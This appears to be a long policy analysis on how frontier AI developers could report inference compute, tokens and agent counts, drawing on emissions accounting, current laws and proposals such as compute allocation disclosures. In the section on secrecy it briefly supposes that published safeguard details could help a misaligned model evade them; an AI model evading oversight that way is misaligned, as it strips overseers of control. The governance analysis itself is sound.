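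A developer that runs its model on its own chips is the simplest case, but the standard still has to define the developer. Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI all belong to larger companies. In its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Epoch AI tries to exclude the parents' core business, such as recommending advertisements, but cannot tell how much of DeepMind's compute supports that business. If only the laboratory had to report, the figures could omit its models' use by other divisions, such as in a search engine or an office program. It would be safer to make the parent company report every run of a frontier model anywhere in the group.

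A developer should count the chips it rents as well as those it owns. Cloud partners own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use, so if reports covered only owned chips, two of the largest developers would appear to run almost nothing. The cloud company would use a separate line to report the capacity it rents out. Epoch AI already makes this distinction in its estimate for DeepMind, which leaves out the chips that Google rents to Anthropic.

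Activity is harder to assign when a cloud partner resells a model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models through their own services, and the developer may have no power to switch those chips to research. Under the operational control test, the activity therefore counts as the cloud company's. Epoch AI instead follows the companies' accounting. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve its models through partners and books all the revenue, so Epoch AI includes those chips in Anthropic's total. Before 2026, OpenAI did not pay for the chips on which Microsoft sold its models and booked only 20% of the revenue, so Epoch AI leaves them out of OpenAI's total. This choice may change Epoch AI's estimates by around 10 to 25%.

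Revenue has become a less reliable guide to which use a developer should report. After a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI stopped receiving a share of the revenue Microsoft earns from hosting OpenAI's models. A reporting boundary based on revenue would now leave out that use, even though a flaw in a model would still affect Microsoft's customers. Developers should therefore report use of their models through partners separately, whether or not they earn anything from it.

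With open weights, the developer publishes the model's parameters and anyone can run a copy. Emissions accounting has a category for the use of sold products, and WBCSD describes how the engineering company ABB estimates it for an electric motor drive. ABB assumes the drive runs 5,000 hours a year for 15 years, and multiplies the electricity it uses by an average emission factor. Use accounts for about 99% of the drive's lifetime emissions, so even a rough estimate is worth having. But ABB knows how many drives it has sold, while the developer of an open model cannot tell whether a download went to a hobbyist or to a company with 10,000 chips, and each download can be copied any number of times. The company that runs a copy should count its use, if it is large enough to have to report.

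A reporting rule that covers only products or sales would miss a developer's internal use, even though it is clear who ran the model. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for US federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation, avoids this gap by defining deployment to include a developer's own use. It argues that models can reach dangerous capabilities inside a company before the public has access to them.

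The last case is a model that writes training data for another model. This is both inference, since a trained model is producing output, and part of training, since the output is used to train a new model. Casper and colleagues count the creation of training data as part of a model's development. That is reasonable for a training threshold but could cause double counting when a developer also reports inference.

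Suppose a developer uses 100 units of compute in a month. It spends 40 on adjusting models' parameters and 60 on inference, of which 35 serve customers, 10 run internal agents and 15 generate training data. Inference by operation is 60 and training by purpose is 55, so a reader who added them would get 115, counting the 15 units of training data generation twice. The standard should assign each unit to one operation and then give it one purpose. Those 15 units would then appear once, as inference for training, and readers could group them with either inference or training, depending on their question. The same rule would cover reinforcement learning, which also mixes the two.

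### The same tokens in three reports

Once the lines are separate, several companies can report the same activity without inflating the total. Consider a legal-research app that uses 100 billion tokens a day. Its maker buys them from a cloud company, which runs an AI developer's model on chips it controls. The developer counts the tokens because its model produced them, the cloud company counts them because its chips did the work, and the app maker counts them because its customers asked for them. Adding the three reports together would give 300 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.

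The developer also serves 400 billion tokens a day directly. With four lines, the day's reports would look like this, in billions of tokens:

| Company | Own models it ran | Others' models it ran | Own models that others ran | Tokens it bought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 400 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Cloud company | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| App maker | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Sum | 400 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

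The whole table adds up to 700 billion tokens, but the models processed only 500 billion. A regulator can get the right total by adding the first two columns, which groups tokens by the company that ran the model, or the first and third, which groups them by the company that developed it. The first grouping is better for studying who controls the chips, and the second for studying how far a flaw in one model could spread.

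The second and third columns should also match, because the cloud company and the developer are counting the same tokens. If the cloud company reported 100 billion tokens and the developer reported 60 billion, one of them would have made a mistake or used a different definition. The comparison only works if both companies report. Google and Microsoft might have to anyway, but a smaller cloud company might not. The developer's third column would then be the only record, and their contract should require the cloud company to supply the number.

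The app maker's figure adds nothing to either total. It could help a ministry learn which industries use AI, but a reporting duty on frontier developers would not cover most app makers.

### OpenAI's $20 billion difference

Accountants already face this problem with AI companies' revenue. In September 2026 several news outlets reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (a recent period's sales projected over a year) was $70 billion. In October the figure turned out to be $50 billion, as *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) explained. *OpenAI's September annualized revenue nears $50 billion, less than previously indicated*, a Reuters story carried by KSL, also attributes the lower figure to what OpenAI told investors.

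The difference came from sales through partners. When a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service, Anthropic can record the full $100 as revenue and list the cloud company's cut as an expense. OpenAI records only its own share of some partner sales. Investors had wanted a figure comparable to Anthropic's, and the $70 billion was an attempt to calculate one using Anthropic's method. Both methods comply with US accounting rules. Mills quotes an accounting professor who says the choice depends on how each company sees its role, including who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

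The same $20 billion gap could reflect different amounts of use of OpenAI's models through partners. If OpenAI kept a fifth of what those customers paid, $25 billion of partner sales would explain the gap. If it kept half, it would take $40 billion. An outsider's estimate of tokens from revenue would therefore depend on the accounting choice, and could suggest that Anthropic's models processed more tokens than OpenAI's merely because Anthropic recorded more of each sale.

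In financial reporting, detailed rules constrain the choice between the two methods, and auditors check it. AI reporting would have neither at first. Even with these safeguards, the $70 billion figure circulated for weeks before the explanation became public. Companies that publish a token count should state next to it whether it includes use through partners.

### What freedom over boundaries did to emissions reports

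When companies could choose their own boundaries, readers often could not compare their totals. A narrow boundary can also leave out most of a company's emissions. In Sweden, DHL's Nordic express business reported 7,265 tonnes in Scope 1, 52 in Scope 2 and 327,634 in Scope 3, mostly from transport companies it hired. A report without Scope 3 would have included about 2% of the total.

In *Harmonizing corporate carbon footprints* (2021), Klaassen and Stoll looked for three causes of gaps in corporate emissions reports: companies gave different figures in different places, counted only part of a category, or left out whole activities. In their case study of the technology sector, the reports omitted half of total emissions. The omissions were in Scope 3, where the GHG Protocol gives companies the most discretion. The GHG Management Institute's *What is GHG Accounting?* argues for a narrower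 set of indirect emissions that every company in an industry would count in the same way. AI reporting would likewise be more useful with a few items required of every developer than with a long list of optional ones.

The large cloud companies have differed in how they report even their own electricity use. The trade publication Latitude Media found their reports on 2023 virtually impossible to compare. Google gave a figure for its data centres' electricity use, which had risen 17% in a year. Microsoft gave no such annual figure, and Amazon reported electricity use only for the company as a whole.

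Scope 2 also lets companies choose how to calculate emissions, so two companies that agree on the electricity used can still report different totals. A location-based figure applies the average emissions of the local grid. A market-based figure reflects the company's contracts, including certificates it has bought from renewable generators. A data centre that uses a billion kilowatt-hours on a grid emitting 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour has location-based emissions of 400,000 tonnes. If its owner buys enough certificates, its market-based emissions can be zero, although the same power stations supply it. Under the Protocol, companies should report both figures, but Amazon did not publish a location-based one.

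AI reporting would have a similar problem if a developer could use a contract to remove compute from its total, for instance by having a partner agree to take responsibility for it. Developers should report the physical count first and any contractual adjustment on a separate line. The Protocol is considering a similar separation, in which companies would report physical emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate projects in three statements (GHG Protocol, 2026).

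The Protocol's revision would also narrow the choice of organisational boundary. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard Revisions Phase 1 Progress Update* (2025) proposes to drop equity share, which only 2% of companies disclosing through CDP, a large environmental disclosure platform, used in 2023. It recommends financial control, matched to the company's financial accounts. Emissions under a company's operational control but outside its financial control would be reported separately from the main total. Companies could still choose operational control alone, but would have to explain why. The draft also limits exclusions to 1% of Scope 1 emissions and 1% of Scope 2 emissions.

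Financial control may suit emissions, but it would be a poor main boundary for AI because developers rent so many of their chips. Minutes published by GHG Protocol (2026) record a related objection from several members of its working group, who opposed tying emissions to the leased assets on a company's balance sheet. Accounting rules exempt short-term and low-value leases, so equipment that a company operates could fall outside its boundary. This could happen with a developer that rents chips for a few months at a time.

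The revision has been slow. The current edition dates from 2004, and the public consultation on its replacement, now a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization, will not begin until the second quarter of 2027. OneStop ESG gives a target publication date of the end of 2028. The revision is difficult partly because many other rules depend on the standard. GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026) counts more than 40 jurisdictions that are adopting, or plan to adopt, an international disclosure rule that relies on it. An AI standard would be easier to tighten before companies and laws depended on it.

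### Restating earlier periods

Even a fixed boundary moves when a company buys or sells a business. The Protocol then has the company recalculate its base year.

WBCSD gives the example of a company called Gamma, whose two units emit 25 tonnes each in the base year and 30 each in the second year. At the start of the third year, Gamma buys a plant that emits 20 tonnes, which takes its total to 80, a rise of 60% from the original 50. But the plant emitted 15 tonnes in the base year under its former owner, so Gamma restates its base year as 65 tonnes, and the rise becomes 23%. Gamma doesn't adjust for the growth of its original units, because their emissions actually increased.

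The same rule applies when a company sells a business, outsources an activity or takes one back. AI developers would need it often. If the developer in the token example moved its partner-served traffic onto chips it rents, the tokens it ran itself would jump from 400 billion a day to 500 billion, with no increase in use. Restating the earlier months would remove the jump. The total by developer would not need restating, since it was 500 billion before and after the move.

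An acquisition can also shift tokens from one line of a report to another without changing the total. When a developer buys an app maker that was already its customer, the tokens it supplies to that company move from external sales to use within the group. Unless the developer restates its earlier figures, a reader might mistake this for sudden growth in internal deployment.

Changes of method, such as a new conversion ratio for a type of chip, also need recalculation. The Protocol requires recalculation when a company discovers significant errors too, and it applies the rule to both increases and decreases.

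The standard lets each company decide what counts as a significant change, provided it discloses the threshold. The California Climate Action Registry, a voluntary programme, set the threshold itself at a cumulative 10% of base-year emissions, so four acquisitions of 3% each would together exceed it, although none would alone. An AI regulator should also set the percentage itself, or one developer might restate its figures after a 2% change and another only after a 20% change.

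A single base year would soon be of little use for AI because computing capacity is growing 2.6 times in a year. As an alternative, WBCSD describes a rolling base year, which moves forward at regular intervals. Developers could restate the previous eight quarters after each significant change and publish the old figures beside the new ones, so that readers could see which figures differ.

### Setting the threshold

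Reporting laws usually exempt small companies by setting a threshold, and the unit it applies to, such as a facility, determines which large companies are also exempt. The GHGRP's general threshold of 25,000 tonnes a year for each facility covered about half of US emissions with relatively few reports. Cars, homes and most farms are not covered. Facilities in some industries, including cement, must report whatever their size.

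The threshold applies to what a facility emits directly, so it would be a poor way to find large AI sites. A data centre that burned gas for its own power would cross it at an average load of about 7 megawatts, assuming emissions of 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. One a hundred times larger could stay below it by buying electricity from the grid, because the power station would report those emissions.

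ARI's blueprint instead bases coverage on training. It covers a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations and has also spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. This exempts universities and small firms, as ARI intends, but also companies that matter for deployment. A cloud company that runs open models for millions of people and trains none of its own would not have to report. Neither would a developer whose models were all trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, however many customers it had.

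Because a developer must meet both conditions, one that stopped training and only served its existing models would no longer have to report after a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a developer that made one would normally meet the spending condition too. If the price of chip time fell by a third, it could make one such run a year without having to report. Casper and colleagues recommend instead that either cost or compute be enough to trigger the duty. ARI would have the regulator review the compute figure on a fixed cycle and eventually replace it with a test of capabilities.

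Bahi and colleagues propose that any service handling more than 10 million queries a day should report its energy use and emissions every quarter. They chose this threshold to capture large public services and leave out the many smaller applications. OpenAI handles 2.5 billion prompts a day, which is 250 times the threshold.

The threshold of 10 million queries a day is low in energy terms. At 0.34 watt-hours each, those queries use an average of about 140 kilowatts. On the average US grid, they cause roughly 450 tonnes of emissions a year, less than 2% of the GHGRP's threshold. The rule could therefore cover many services that run on few chips.

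The threshold could also miss some of the heaviest users. A service that completes 100,000 agent tasks a day, at 50 million tokens each, processes 5 trillion tokens a day. Ten million ordinary exchanges of 750 tokens use 7.5 billion, less than a six-hundredth of that. The agent service would be far below the threshold if a query means a request from a person, but above it if a query means a call to the model and each task takes a few hundred calls. The proposal also counts each service separately, so a company with five services at 8 million queries each would not have to report. Internal agents would probably not be counted either, since the threshold is aimed at services for the public.

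For deployment scale, a better trigger would be the inference compute that a whole corporate group controls, including rented chips and internal use. A threshold of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be about half a percent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million at the end of 2025 and Anthropic more than 1 million, so either company would have crossed the threshold if it used a tenth of its chips for inference. A large company that hosts open models could also cross it. The regulator would have to revise the threshold as models became more efficient. It could also require reports at any size for a few uses, such as agents doing AI research at a frontier developer, as the GHGRP does for cement.

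The rule should also let companies stop reporting, but not move in and out of the system as demand changes each quarter. Under the GHGRP, a facility can generally stop reporting after five consecutive years below 25,000 tonnes, or three below 15,000. An AI company might be allowed to stop after four consecutive quarters below the threshold, or two below half of it.

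## What AI developers must report now, and what has been proposed

No law in force requires a frontier developer to report its total inference compute or the number of agents it runs. The EU's count of active users comes closest to measuring deployment, but it covers only certain services. Other laws require developers to describe risks, training or buildings, and a developer could comply with all of them without revealing how much it runs its models.

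### State laws on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law on 29 September 2025. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework for assessing the risks of their models, according to Alston Privacy, a law firm's blog. A developer counts as large if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and its corporate group has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days.

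The part of SB 53 closest to deployment scale covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from that use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. A catastrophe here means, roughly, an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

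Charnock and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify what a developer must disclose about its internal deployments. A company with 30,000 agents and one with 300 could send the same summary, saying it had assessed the risk and found it low. The summaries are exempt from California's public records law, so outsiders can't check whether any developer volunteers the number of agents it has.

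The definition of a frontier model leaves another gap. The summaries cover internal use of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and Anthropic has disclosed that training most of its 2026 Claude models used fewer. On a plain reading, Anthropic could run any number of agents internally on those models without including them in its summaries.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but does not apply yet. It starts on 1 January 2027, according to the compliance website AI Law Tracker. The act will require developers to have safety frameworks and to report safety incidents within 72 hours, but not to count agents or inference.

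Without such a count, officials can't turn incident reports into rates. Four serious incidents in 10 million agent runs is 100 times the rate of four in a billion, but the reports would look the same.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must keep technical documentation that includes the compute used for training and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, and must give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The Act does not require a running total of inference.

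The Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, goes a little further. Its documentation form has a line for inference compute, but this covers only the operations a model needs for a set task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. By the usual rule of two operations per parameter for each token, a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^16 operations for that task. This figure doesn't depend on how many tokens the developer's customers generate. A regulator could scale it up to the total number of tokens to estimate total inference compute, but the form has no field for that total.

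Measure 7.1 of the Code requires developers of the most capable models to describe how people have used a model and are likely to use it, including its role in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. This covers internal deployment, which many product laws do not. But the measure requires only a description, so a developer could comply by writing that its engineers use the model to write and test code. The Code is also voluntary. When it came out in July 2025, Meta declined to sign and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

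The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive separately requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment to report each year on electricity, water, waste heat and server capacity, among other things. A site with about 350 H100s would reach that threshold, if each uses 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server's power. The Commission publishes totals and keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

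The building's operator files these reports, so a developer that rents chips there might not file anything. The reports also don't separate AI from other computing, or inference from training. The rules show that governments can collect data about many computing sites, but the data don't describe the models running there.

### What investors learn

Listed developers such as Alphabet and Meta must publish audited accounts and tell investors about anything material to the business. Their filings show how much they spend on data centres, but no US securities rule specifically requires a count of tokens, GPU-hours or agents. Alphabet's chief executive gave a token count on an earnings call, but the company chose the measure and could have left it out.

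Once a company publishes such a measure in its filings, it has less freedom in how it reports it. In 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission advised that companies should define their performance measures, explain how they calculate them and disclose significant changes of method. Companies can still drop a measure. In 2024 Meta stopped publishing daily and monthly user numbers for Facebook and gave one figure for people using any of its apps. A reporting duty would prevent an AI developer from making a similar switch when its figures began to attract interest.

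### The 2024 plan for quarterly compute reports

The United States came close to requiring regular compute reports in 2024. Under President Biden's 2023 executive order, the Commerce Department proposed that companies report every quarter on any training run of more than 10^26 operations, and on any computing cluster that had very fast links between its machines and could perform more than 10^20 operations a second for AI training. The reports would have covered both current activity and plans for the next six months. A cluster at that threshold would contain about 100,000 H100 chips, assuming 10^15 operations a second per chip.

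Companies would then have had 30 days to answer questions about their training, their security and the results of their safety tests. Officials would have learned where the largest clusters were, but not how much of each cluster's time went to serving customers or running internal agents. A company that reported training a model could then have run a million agents on it without reporting them.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before the department had issued a final rule, and the proposal went no further. The proposal had relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives presidents broad powers over industry. A reporting duty in its own statute would be harder for a new president to end.

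### Bills in Congress

One bill does mention the compute used to run models. In March, three members of the U.S. House of Representatives introduced the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, which would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) write disclosure rules for large models. The rules would have to cover "the computational power used to train and operate a foundation model".

"Operate" could mean several things. For a model with 100 billion active parameters that generates a trillion tokens a day, a developer might report 2 × 10^11 operations per token, 7.3 × 10^25 operations a year, or the number of chips needed to run one copy. Only the yearly figure measures deployment scale. The FTC would have to choose among these measures, and would review its rules every year.

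The bill covers a model if it meets any one of several tests, including training with more than 10^26 operations or having more than 10 million monthly users. The user count includes people who reach the model through another company's product. A developer near the user threshold would therefore have to estimate its users, but the bill's list of required disclosures doesn't include that estimate. The bill exempts fully open-source models.

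Two Democratic and two Republican senators introduced the AI Systems Transparency Act in September, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The FTC would enforce the bill's disclosure requirements for certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). The bill would help measure deployment only if companies had to disclose how much they run their models, not just how they build and test them.

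Choosing the FTC may itself cause opposition. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* quotes TechNet, an industry group, supporting federal transparency rules. But Neil Chilson, a former FTC chief technologist, warned in the same article that companies might distrust the agency's rulemaking.

Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules that vary with the developer's size. The sponsors' summary, as described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, audits, incident reports and ongoing assessments, but no count of agents or inference.

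Some developers also want legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes laws built on risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. The proposal does not include deployment reports, but officials could hardly enforce the speed limits without knowing how much compute and how many agents a company devotes to AI research.

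### Filings on automated research

ARI's blueprint has the most detailed plan for regular filings. The plan is based partly on the rules for listed US companies, which file regular reports and must also disclose certain major events quickly. Each frontier developer would report every quarter on how far it had automated its AI research, and again within four business days of discovering a material change.

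The main figure would be the share of compute that goes to autonomous work in each of four categories of research. Developers could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI had replaced, but only as a supplement. They would also report how much of the AI's output people check.

Congress would set the broad categories and leave the measurement rules to the regulator. The definition of a material change would probably matter most. AI led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work in February and about 26% in August, an average rise of roughly four percentage points a month. If the regulator required an extra filing after every five-point rise, Anthropic would have owed one about every five weeks. With a 15-point threshold, it might have filed only its quarterly reports.

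ARI's plan would not require a count of agents. But to decide whether human oversight is meaningful, officials would consider whether AI produces more work than supervisors can properly assess, which is hard to judge without a count. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August. If a hypothetical 2,000 people had shared the checking, each would have had to review 500,000 decisions that month, or nearly one a second during working hours.

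The filings ARI proposed would not cover customers' use of AI. When DiMolfetta reported the proposal, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers. A narrow request about research may have seemed more achievable than one for a full account of deployment.

Charnock and colleagues also concentrate on internal use but cover more of it. They list example disclosures in four groups: what internally deployed models can do, how the developer uses them, what safeguards it has, and who is in charge. Several of these disclosures relate to scale. A developer would state which kinds of work the models do, whether they usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without human steering, and roughly how many employees have access. It would also report what proportion of changes to its training systems a human expert reviews.

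The paper's compute figure is the share of internal inference that runs on internally deployed models, averaged over a month. The paper defines those models unusually, as any that do privileged work inside the company, such as AI research or maintaining key infrastructure, even if the public can use them too. Elsewhere, though, it describes the figure as a comparison between internally deployed models and public ones.

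The difference could be large. Suppose a developer's researchers do 80% of its internal inference with a public model and 15% with an unreleased one. Office staff account for the remaining 5%, using a different public model that does no privileged work. The share for internally deployed models is 95% under the paper's definition and 15% if public models don't count. A regulator would do better to ask for each model's share separately. It would also need the total, because percentages don't show whether the company ran a thousand agents or a million.

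### How VCAD would work

Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures would cover all of a company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Dean and Larsen describe the process in three steps.

The company first logs every job on its chips. Besides GPU-hours, it may record who started the job, what data the job used, a transcript, and whether the output was later used for training.

The company then converts the hours on different chips into a common unit and uses AI and human reviewers to classify each job, mainly by whether it helped make models more capable. A job that helped at all counts as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. The company estimates idle compute separately, including spare machines, breakdowns and new equipment not yet in use.

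Finally, it publishes the share of compute in each category, and an independent auditor checks the result. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, the shares are:

| Use of compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

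The shares before reallocation add up to 98%. Rounding could explain the gap, but the illustration also shows 2% for customer traffic that the company later uses for training, and readers may not know whether to add it to the total. A reporting form would need to state which categories overlap.

The published shares would also hide most internal deployment. Dean and Larsen split internal inference between capabilities research and other research, so the 64% could be mostly training runs or mostly agents writing code. The company's log would contain the breakdown, and publishing internal inference as its own line would make VCAD much more useful for measuring deployment.

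The second column shows the next stage of Dean and Larsen's plan to slow AI development. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that almost any such plan needs a full account of a company's chips. For example, a company that agreed not to use its newest model for research could break the agreement by running the model on chips that nobody was monitoring.

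Lifland would also rather limit everyday research than only delay large training runs. If researchers keep finding better methods while a company waits to train, the unused improvements build up. The company could then make a sudden leap when it resumes training, or a rival could steal the methods in the meantime.

Slowing development and disclosing compute are separate aims. A government could require the disclosures without ever imposing a cap, just as the GHGRP collected emissions data and no carbon price followed. But companies that oppose a slowdown have a reason to resist the disclosures too, since VCAD would make a cap much easier to enforce.

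The two aims could also conflict. In the illustration, the share of compute that serves customers rises from 19% to 51%. If total compute stayed the same, customers would get 2.7 times as much, and the number of agents working for them could grow by a similar factor. Someone who mainly fears runaway AI research might consider that a good trade, but someone worried about frequent, modest harms would want to know what the extra agents were doing.

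The proposals with enough detail to compare differ as follows:

| Proposal | Compute | Agents | Use | How often | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly research filings | Share used for autonomous work, by type of research | No count; rates of human review | Research only | Every quarter, and within four business days of a material change | Regulator; public summaries on safety and oversight |
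| House transparency bill | Computing power to train and operate each model | No count | User numbers help decide coverage, but companies need not report them | FTC would decide | Some figures public, others for the FTC only |
| Internal deployment disclosures | Share of internal inference by type of model | No count; typical time without human steering | Kinds of internal task; number of staff with access | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | Public summary; details for regulators or trusted evaluators |
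| VCAD | Share for each purpose, including idle chips | No published count; the log links research jobs to agents | Share that serves customers | Regularly | Public shares; auditors see the log |

None of these would give the public a count of agents. VCAD's log would contain most of the necessary data, and the House bill could require reporting of total inference if the FTC interpreted "operate" broadly.

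### Reasons for secrecy

Developers have reason to keep some of these figures private. Charnock and colleagues warn that compute allocation can reveal research strategy. If the share of a company's compute used for capabilities research jumped from 50% to 64% in a quarter, rivals might guess, months before the new model came out, that the company had begun a large training run. They could then speed up work on their own model or start a similar run.

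The argument that disclosure would help competitors is strongest for detailed breakdowns. A laboratory that learned how its leading rival divided compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning could save months of expensive experiments. A total number of tokens is less helpful because it doesn't show how the developer built the model. Google already publishes such totals to impress investors.

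Charnock and colleagues note that details of a company's safeguards could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade them. The security risk depends on how much detail a company reports. Knowing that a company runs 30,000 agents, a number Anthropic chose to publish, wouldn't help an intruder much. A list of which agents can change production software would help far more, so it should go only to people who need it.

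Companies may also want to avoid embarrassment, since disclosing that agents work for days without supervision could draw criticism and attention from regulators. Charnock and colleagues admit that nobody can fully remove this risk, but argue that developers benefit from finding dangerous practices early. Embarrassment is a poor reason for secrecy under a reporting law, since part of the law's purpose is to let outsiders criticise what companies do.

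The effect on competition between laboratories is harder to judge. Reporting a rise in automated research might encourage rivals to speed up, but they already guess at each other's activity from rumours and job advertisements. If they overestimate each other, accurate figures could calm them. Dean and Larsen hope that verified figures would let companies trust a rival that claims to be slowing down.

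### What Anthropic redacted

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the outside evaluator extensive access to internal data that the public doesn't see. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's list of the data, which includes the compute used for training in each domain, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

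METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at roughly twice their earlier rate. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

METR had negotiated the right to tell readers when Anthropic removed something and whether a conclusion depended on it. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Without that right, readers might have mistaken the remaining evidence for the whole case and found it weak. They still can't judge METR's reasoning for themselves, which matters because METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

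A small omission can change a report's message. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of a risk report that Anthropic issued in August. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

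METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The distinction mattered because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold for faster research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

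Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but preferred a redacted report to none, and he supports a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. Unlike a subpoena, which would get the figures from one company on one occasion, a reporting duty would get comparable figures from every frontier developer, without officials needing to know in advance that there was something worth looking for.

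### How the GHGRP treats business secrets

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to settle a similar dispute over its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program. Under the Clean Air Act, companies can ask the agency to keep trade secrets confidential, but they can't keep emission data secret. In 2011 the EPA went through most of the items on its reporting forms and decided in advance which were public, so it didn't have to argue with thousands of facilities about every number.

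The inputs to emissions calculations were the hard cases. A factory may calculate its emissions from the amount of raw material it uses, which can also reveal how much it produces. These inputs arguably counted as emission data under the law, so the EPA would have had to publish them. Companies objected, and the agency postponed the reporting of many inputs for several years.

In 2014 the agency adopted its own software for handling the most sensitive inputs. A company enters them, and the software calculates the emissions and checks for mistakes. The agency keeps the result but not the inputs, and the company must keep its own records in case an inspector asks for them.

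AI reporting could use the same approach for a model's active parameters, with software that gives the regulator only the total number of operations. But if the regulator published both operations and tokens for a model, anyone could estimate its active parameters by dividing operations by tokens and halving the result. For example, 2 × 10^23 operations and 10^12 tokens would imply about 100 billion active parameters. Publishing tokens for each model and operations only for the whole company would make this much harder.

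The comparison is weaker on what should be public. American law entitles the public to emissions data, even when the data reveal commercial information. A rival can, for example, estimate a cement plant's output from its published emissions. No law gives the public a similar claim to inference figures. An AI company's token count is also close to a sales figure, so developers will say that the whole report is a business secret.

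### Ranges, delays, shares and private filing

The simplest way companies and regulators could protect sensitive figures without withholding everything is to publish ranges. Suppose each band were twice as wide as the one below it, such as 100,000 to 200,000 H100-equivalents and then 200,000 to 400,000. A developer whose inference grew 2.6 times a year, in line with computing capacity, would move up a band about every nine months, so roughly two out of three quarterly reports would show no change. Such bands are acceptable for comparing companies of very different sizes, but not for spotting a sudden shift. Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" was in effect a range too, and it concealed that the estimate was almost at the limit.

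Publishing the exact figure after a delay makes it less useful to rivals. At the same rate of growth, a figure published six months late would be about 62% of the current one, and one published a year late would be 38%. Charnock and colleagues recommend a short delay for information about how internal and public models are related. Researchers who study long-term trends can use delayed figures, but the regulator would need its copy much sooner.

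Reporting only the share of compute devoted to each use hides less than it appears to, because outsiders can estimate a company's total. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic used more than a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the company had published the shares in Dean and Larsen's illustration, anyone could have worked out that at least 190,000 were used to serve customers and 640,000 for capabilities research. The better such estimates are, the less secrecy a company gains by reporting only shares, and readers still have to rely on the estimates for the total.

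Combining several companies' figures is another common way to protect secrets, and ARI wants the government to publish combined reports on automated research. This works well for thousands of factories, but if there are only five frontier developers, each could subtract its own figure from the total. If the five used 40, 35, 15, 7 and 3 units of compute, the second-largest would know that the other four used 65 in total. With good estimates for the three smallest, it could calculate the leader's figure almost exactly.

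Filing only with the regulator gives the strongest protection. ARI would keep most filings confidential and exempt trade secrets from freedom-of-information requests. American courts would probably support this, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that companies need not prove competitive harm to keep such information confidential. They usually need only treat it as private and have the government's promise to do the same.

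Confidential filing has drawbacks, though. Tomar found no significant fall in emissions while American companies reported only to the EPA, and outside researchers can't correct a regulator that misreads figures they never see. Lifland regards public disclosure as desirable but less necessary than verification. That makes sense if officials are going to enforce a limit, but publication matters more if companies only have to report.

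A law could therefore copy the EPA and decide item by item what to make public. Total tokens and agent-hours for customers could be public after one quarter, since a delayed total reveals little about how a company builds its models. The permissions of internal agents and breakdowns by research method should go only to the regulator. ARI's choice to publish summaries about safety and human oversight is sensible, because those figures are useful to the public and less valuable to competitors.

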